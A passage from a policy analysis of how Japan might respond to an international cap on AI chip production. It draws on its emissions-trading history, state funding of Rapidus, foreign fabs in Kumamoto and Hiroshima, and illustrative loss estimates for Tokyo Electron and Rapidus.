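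The limit also moves with production. According to METI's *Emissions Trading System Subcommittee Interim Report*, a plant generally gets more allowances if its output over two years averages at least 7.5% above the baseline, and new plants receive allowances too. METI did not want to discourage companies from expanding. Climate Integrate therefore says the scheme has no overall cap. *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase* (2026), published by ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon markets, calls the sum of all allowances a fixed limit, but that sum rises with output, so it is not fixed in the usual sense.

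These features help to explain why industry accepted the scheme. Keidanren broadly supported starting it in its comments on the draft rules (February 2026). It wanted low prices at first, better protection against production moving abroad, and quick revisions if Japanese industry suffered, and thought the floor price of 1,700 yen should take account of prices in China and South Korea. Environmentalists saw the same concessions as a weakness. Kiko Network argued in December 2025 that the reduction rates set for each industry would achieve little.

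### Do voluntary trials lead to duties?

The GX-ETS looks like a model for what may now be happening with AI, where the government wants to add penalties to a law that began without any. But earlier emissions schemes show that a voluntary trial often does not become binding. The trading scheme of the 2000s ended, and Keidanren's plan ran for about fifteen years before another voluntary plan replaced it in 2013.

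The government had already planned to make the limits compulsory when the latest trial began. In July 2023 the cabinet adopted a strategy to start full operation in fiscal 2026, according to PwC's *脱炭素成長型経済構造への円滑な移行の推進に関する法律（GX 推進法）の改正* (2025), a legal newsletter. The government also had a financial reason to keep to its timetable, because it is borrowing 20 trillion yen to subsidise green investment and plans to repay this from a levy on fossil fuels and, from 2033, from selling allowances to power companies. Companies therefore received subsidies before they faced the full cost of the levy and allowances.

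Foreign examples also mattered. The EU had run a compulsory emissions trading scheme since 2005 and South Korea since 2015, so Japanese companies would not be the first to face one. This supports the explanation that Japan accepts limits when its competitors have them.

The AI Promotion Act set no date for mandatory rules and had no subsidies tied to it. The government began to consider penalties because companies refused to cooperate and AI models became more dangerous. The emissions and AI cases followed a similar sequence for different reasons, so a voluntary phase alone is weak evidence of whether a duty will follow. If Japan began asking chipmakers for voluntary production reports, the best sign that a quota was coming would be a date in law or a cabinet plan.

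### Why a chip cap would be harder to meet

Japan could accept the Kyoto target partly because there were many ways to meet it. Its emissions were 7.4 percentage points above the target before counting forests and credits. If Japan were that far above a chip quota, its factories would have to make fewer chips. Producers might trade quotas, but one country could then make more only if another made less, and few countries make AI chips. If an agreement instead limited the world's total stock of computing power, producers could conceivably offset new chips by destroying old ones. Nobody has designed such a system, and inspectors would need to know where the old chips were.

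Governments would also have to leave out the two features that made the GX-ETS acceptable to Japanese industry. The first lets companies pay a fixed price to exceed their quotas. The most profitable chipmakers would pay it, since AI chips sell for far more than they cost to make. The second is an allowance that grows with demand, which would defeat the purpose of a cap.

The costs of a cap on AI chips would also be more concentrated. Taxpayers, electricity customers and hundreds of companies shared the cost of cutting emissions, and few paid enough to organise against it. A chip cap would affect a small number of chipmakers and their suppliers, each with a strong reason to lobby. But the government could compensate a few companies more easily than a whole economy.

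A hard production quota would also revive a legal question from the emissions scheme. PwC reports that before making the GX-ETS compulsory, officials set up a study group on constitutional and administrative law, because the scheme would restrict the freedom to do business. A quota would restrict that freedom more, but the group's work gives officials a starting point, and parliament did pass the emissions law.

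A chip cap could satisfy Japan on coverage more easily than Kyoto did. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin with the United States and China, whose absence Japan complained about in 2010. If the other main producers joined, it could cover almost all AI chips, whereas Kyoto covered 27% of emissions. A Japanese government that applied its 2010 arguments consistently would find it hard to call such a cap unfair. A cap that left out either the United States or China would invite the same refusal.

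Japan's bargaining over forests suggests that it would probably use its position as a supplier to seek a concession, such as a larger quota or looser rules for equipment, before joining a chip cap. The length of the agreement would also matter. Japan kept its Kyoto commitment until the period ended, then declined to renew it. It faced no penalty under the Protocol for leaving at that point, because the penalty for missing a target applied only in the next period. If a chip cap also came up for renewal every few years, Japan might find it easier to sign, but other countries could not count on Japan to stay.

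## Rapidus and the state's investment in chip production

A cap on AI chips would be harder to soften than Japan's Kyoto target, and it would fall on an industry that the government is paying to rebuild. The state has committed about 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $16 billion) to one company, Rapidus, which has yet to start commercial production. How much Japan would lose depends largely on when the cap begins. If it began today, Japan would lose almost no production of finished chips, but its toolmakers would immediately lose a lot of business.

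### A chipmaker built on public money

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in August 2022: Toyota, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Denso, Kioxia and the bank MUFG. Japanese companies had long ago stopped competing at the leading edge of logic chips, the processors that do calculations. Rapidus is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Its factory in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, uses technology licensed from IBM to make 2-nanometre chips, a name for the newest class of chips rather than a measurement of any part. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, describes the company's pitch as speed and flexibility for smaller customers who want an alternative to Taiwan. The government also wants a source of advanced chips close to home for security reasons.

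Almost all of Rapidus's funding is public. In April 2026 METI approved another 631.5 billion yen, raising cumulative state support since fiscal 2022 to as much as 2,454 billion yen (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid*, 2026). Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) gives 2,354 billion for research and development alone, so Jiji's total probably includes 100 billion yen that the state had paid for shares. In June the state bought another 150 billion yen of shares (3D InCites, 2026), which brings the total to about 2.6 trillion yen. METI plans around 300 billion yen of subsidies for fiscal 2027, according to Argus Media.

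Private investors have put in about 175 billion yen, or one yen for every fifteen from the state. The founders paid 7.3 billion of this at the start, and 32 companies, including the founders, paid the rest early in 2026. Rapidus is seeking around 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion yen in loans, which the government will guarantee. TrendForce reported after the early 2026 round that many investors were still waiting to see how the company would do. Serious talk of a cap on AI chips would give them another reason to wait.

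The state holds its shares in Rapidus through the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also houses the AI Safety Institute. After the early 2026 funding round, the agency was the largest shareholder, with 11.5% of the votes. If Japan asked the institute to help measure a cap, the institute would be working inside an agency whose investment the cap could damage.

Rapidus also connects Japan's AI companies to chip production. Its shareholders include SoftBank, which reported under the Hiroshima framework, and Fujitsu, which had a member on the study group that prepared the AI Promotion Act. The toolmakers, by contrast, took little part in Japan's AI rules.

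### Pilot results, customers and the delay

Rapidus began processing wafers with an EUV lithography machine in April 2025 and had printed 2-nanometre circuits by July. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked. In an April 2026 statement carried by Design & Reuse, the company reported that it had verified Japan's first 2-nanometre gate-all-around transistor and was starting full operation of a pilot line for packaging.

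A working transistor is an early step. Every advanced processor also contains SRAM, fast on-chip memory for data the processor is about to use. An SRAM cell consists of several closely matched transistors, and a processor may have hundreds of millions of cells, so small manufacturing errors quickly show up in SRAM. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in November that Rapidus had not yet made a working SRAM cell. Rapidus had planned to do so by the summer. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, thought mass production in 2027 was at risk.

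On 3 December Rapidus dropped its plan to release chips for all its customers at once. It will now start with simpler chips, which will go into production by March 2028, while others will wait until fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029) or later, according to a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Faisal, relying on Nikkei, says the simpler chips are standard ones for cars and robots and the delayed ones are processors for AI data centres. Rapidus attributes the delay to customers' rising technical demands, but missing the SRAM target may also have contributed.

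The company also lacks firm orders. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that more than 60 companies were in talks with Rapidus in July but none had signed an agreement for volume production. Fujitsu plans to have an AI processor made on the following generation, 1.4 nanometres, and Canon is interested in image chips, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). The state is paying to create customers as well. A government research agency will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan about 76 billion yen to develop AI chips, and the two companies are expected to have Rapidus make them, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*.

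If everything goes well, Rapidus would start 1.4-nanometre production around 2029. Jiji Press's *Japan's Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025) also reports plans for a second factory. TSMC and Samsung are already producing 2-nanometre chips.

### Kumamoto and Hiroshima

Foreign companies may make AI hardware in Japan before Rapidus does. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto began volume production at the end of 2024, with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority shareholders. The plant makes 12- to 28-nanometre chips, mostly for cars, cameras and industrial machines. These are too old for data centres, and a cap on AI chips would probably not cover them.

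TSMC originally intended its second Kumamoto plant for 6- and 7-nanometre chips, but in February 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told Takaichi that the plant would make 3-nanometre chips, the generation used in leading AI processors. Micron plans to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Hiroshima, with shipments expected from about 2028.

| Project | Product | Public money promised | AI chips or HBM |
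|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Chitose | 2 nm logic | About 2.6 trillion yen | Fiscal 2028 or later |
| TSMC, first Kumamoto plant | 12–28 nm logic | Up to 476 billion yen | None |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto plant | 3 nm logic (planned) | Up to 732 billion yen | Possible |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Memory, including HBM | Up to 500 billion yen | About 2028 |

The total is about 4.3 trillion yen. More than half went to Rapidus, which has produced the least so far. This suggests that the government wants a Japanese chipmaker, not only chips made in Japan. That would matter if an agreement set quotas by where chips were made, because TSMC's output from Kumamoto would count against Japan's quota, and TSMC and Rapidus would compete for it.

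### The 370 trillion yen target

The chip factories are part of a much larger plan. On 24 June 2026 the government estimated that public and private investment in 17 strategic fields would exceed 370 trillion yen (about $2.3 trillion) by 2040. News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push* lists 78.5 trillion yen for semiconductors and 10.5 trillion yen for "physical AI" (AI that operates robots and other machines), which together make up 24% of the total. Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*, gives a higher figure for AI and chips, 101.6 trillion yen, or 27%. The extra 12.6 trillion yen probably covers related items.

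This figure is an unbudgeted estimate of combined spending by companies and the state, based partly on asking companies about their plans. The 17 working groups had 186 participants, including business people whose firms would make the investments. A cap on AI chips would therefore disrupt plans that industry had helped to write. The semiconductor estimate alone averages about 5 trillion yen a year up to fiscal 2040, so even a moderate cap could cause a visible investment shortfall in the government's main economic strategy.

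The government has since made it harder to retreat from its investment. In July it approved the strategy and relaxed long-standing limits on public spending to help pay for it (Li, 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). On 6 November it chose 28 of 62 products and technologies as priorities, including chips and AI. Takaichi told the meeting that large-scale support was "essential for establishing a domestic semiconductor supply chain" (*Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments*, 2026). The government will write an implementation plan by the end of the year and treat the next five years as a period of intensive investment. Any negotiations on a chip cap in the near future would take place during that period.

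### Third place in AI as a security aim

The government also plans to put its AI ambitions into the country's three main national security documents, which it last revised in December 2022. On 25 November 2026 it showed an outline of their economic security sections to the ruling party, which broadly approved. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that in the new versions Japan will:

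- aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China
- reduce its reliance on other countries' AI
- acquire a technological advantage that makes it indispensable to other countries
- invest intensively in automated driving and physical AI

Japan had not adopted the documents when the outline appeared. The government planned to revise them before the end of the year, and no cabinet decision had been reported by 5 December, so the wording could still change.

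If the government adopts this wording, a cap would become a question for the defence and foreign ministries as much as for METI. Relying less on foreign AI requires computing power that Japan controls, and a cap that divided production according to current shares would leave Japan with very little of its own. The goal of being indispensable is easier to reconcile with a cap, because chip factories would still need Japanese photoresist, wafers and spare parts. The goal of third place would lead Japan to resist a cap that fixed its present position, but it might like one that reserved the third-largest quota for Japan. South Korea and Taiwan make far more chips and would surely object to that.

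Japan's emphasis on physical AI makes a compromise on chip limits easier. Robots and cars need large numbers of moderately powerful chips, the kind Rapidus now intends to make first. If the limits defined AI chips as data-centre processors only, Japan could keep expanding in physical AI. So Japanese negotiators would probably fight harder over the definition than over the size of the cap.

### What a cap would cost a toolmaker

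A cap would cost Japan's toolmakers money immediately. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, had sales of about 2.4 trillion yen and an operating profit of about 700 billion yen in the year to March 2025. Equipment sales have risen since then, so the losses today would probably be larger than the ones calculated here. The rest of the example rests on assumptions:

1. Factories that make AI chips and HBM account for 30% of sales, or 720 billion yen.
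2. Three-quarters of those sales are machines for new capacity. The rest is parts and maintenance for existing machines, which a cap would not stop.
3. Each 100 yen of lost sales costs 45 yen of profit, because the company buys fewer components but keeps its engineers and buildings.

If a cap stopped all new AI chip capacity, the company would lose 540 billion yen of sales a year (720 billion × 0.75), or 22.5% of its total. Its profit would fall by 243 billion yen, about a third. If the cap halved new capacity instead, both losses would be half as large. The AI share is the least certain number, so the table shows results for three values.

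| AI-related share of sales | Sales lost if new capacity stops | Sales lost if it is halved | Profit lost if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 360 billion yen | 180 billion yen | 162 billion yen (23%) |
| 30% | 540 billion yen | 270 billion yen | 243 billion yen (35%) |
| 40% | 720 billion yen | 360 billion yen | 324 billion yen (46%) |

Some companies would do worse. Advantest makes the machines that test AI processors and HBM, and AI may well account for more than half of its sales. At 60%, with the same split between machines and maintenance, it would lose 45% of its sales if no new capacity were added.

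The example leaves out some things that would reduce the harm. Memory companies that could not expand HBM production might build ordinary memory lines, which use many of the same machines. But the calculation covers only one year, and a long freeze would also take away the market growth that equipment companies count on when they plan their research.

These losses are large for one company but manageable for the state. The state's support for Rapidus averages about 520 billion yen a year over the five fiscal years from 2022 to 2026. Replacing Tokyo Electron's lost profit in the middle case would cost less than half of that. Compensating the whole equipment industry would cost several times more.

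### What a quota based on past output would cost Rapidus

A quota based on past production favours existing producers. Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. If half its wafers were AI chips at every stage after those delayed chips arrive, and each wafer sold for 3 million yen (about $19,000), the factory would bring in 900 billion yen a year at full output, including 450 billion yen from AI chips.

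| Year used to set the quota | AI wafers allowed a month | Annual sales lost at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Any year before AI production starts | 0 | 450 billion yen |
| First AI year, at 6,000 wafers a month in total | 3,000 | 342 billion yen |
| First year at 25,000 wafers a month in total | 12,500 | None |

In the first case, Rapidus would lose half its planned revenue without having broken any rule, while TSMC could keep selling as much as before and would lose only its growth. Rapidus could use the idle production lines for standard chips, but Faisal expects high-volume orders to be mainly for the AI chips. The company aims for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029, which either of the first two cases could prevent.

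Japan could reasonably respond to such a rule by pointing to its own emissions trading scheme, which gives allowances to new plants, and asking for the same treatment in a chip agreement. Its negotiators might propose quotas based on capacity under construction. Other countries would be wary, since any government could then announce a factory to claim a larger share.

### Why a late entrant might accept a cap

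Japan makes almost no AI chips, so it has less to lose from a cap than a country that makes most of them. Its investment plans are still usually a reason to expect it to refuse one. A cap adopted in 2027 would close no AI chip line in Japan, but by 2030 a cap might limit Rapidus, TSMC's second plant and Micron's HBM at once. If the government thinks a cap is coming anyway, it would do better to negotiate early, as long as it secured a quota for the factories it is building.

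A freeze on the leading chipmakers' progress might even help Rapidus catch up. TrendForce reports that Kazunari Ishimaru, the company's chief technology officer, hopes to cut its lag behind TSMC to about six months by the 1-nanometre generation, which would be easier if TSMC stopped advancing. But the November 2025 draft would restrict research that improves the making of AI chips, and it is unclear whether the technical body would let a company develop methods its rivals already knew. South Korea's memory makers gained in the 1980s while Japanese companies held back, but they were outside the agreement of that time, whereas Rapidus would be bound by the new one.

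Scarcity could also make a small quota valuable. If Rapidus could make only half the AI chips it had planned, but their price doubled, its revenue from them would be the same and its costs would be lower. If Rapidus still had trouble with SRAM, Japan could let TSMC use the quota in Kumamoto. A government that doubted the project might also rather blame an international agreement than admit that 2.6 trillion yen had been badly spent, although nothing suggests that Takaichi's cabinet has such doubts. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said in April that the government would "spare no effort" to make the production plan succeed, and in October that it would support Rapidus until the company became financially viable.

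These arguments work better if the government wants Rapidus to make money than if it wants chips that would still be available during a war over Taiwan. Neither compensation nor a quota that Japan leased to someone else would supply those chips. A cap based on existing production would also keep most of the world's AI chipmaking in Taiwan, which is the dependence that Rapidus is supposed to reduce. Japan could still accept such a cap if the agreement let it build a modest amount of new capacity at home while Taiwan and South Korea closed some of theirs, but it would be asking them to do this for a factory that has not yet made a working memory cell.
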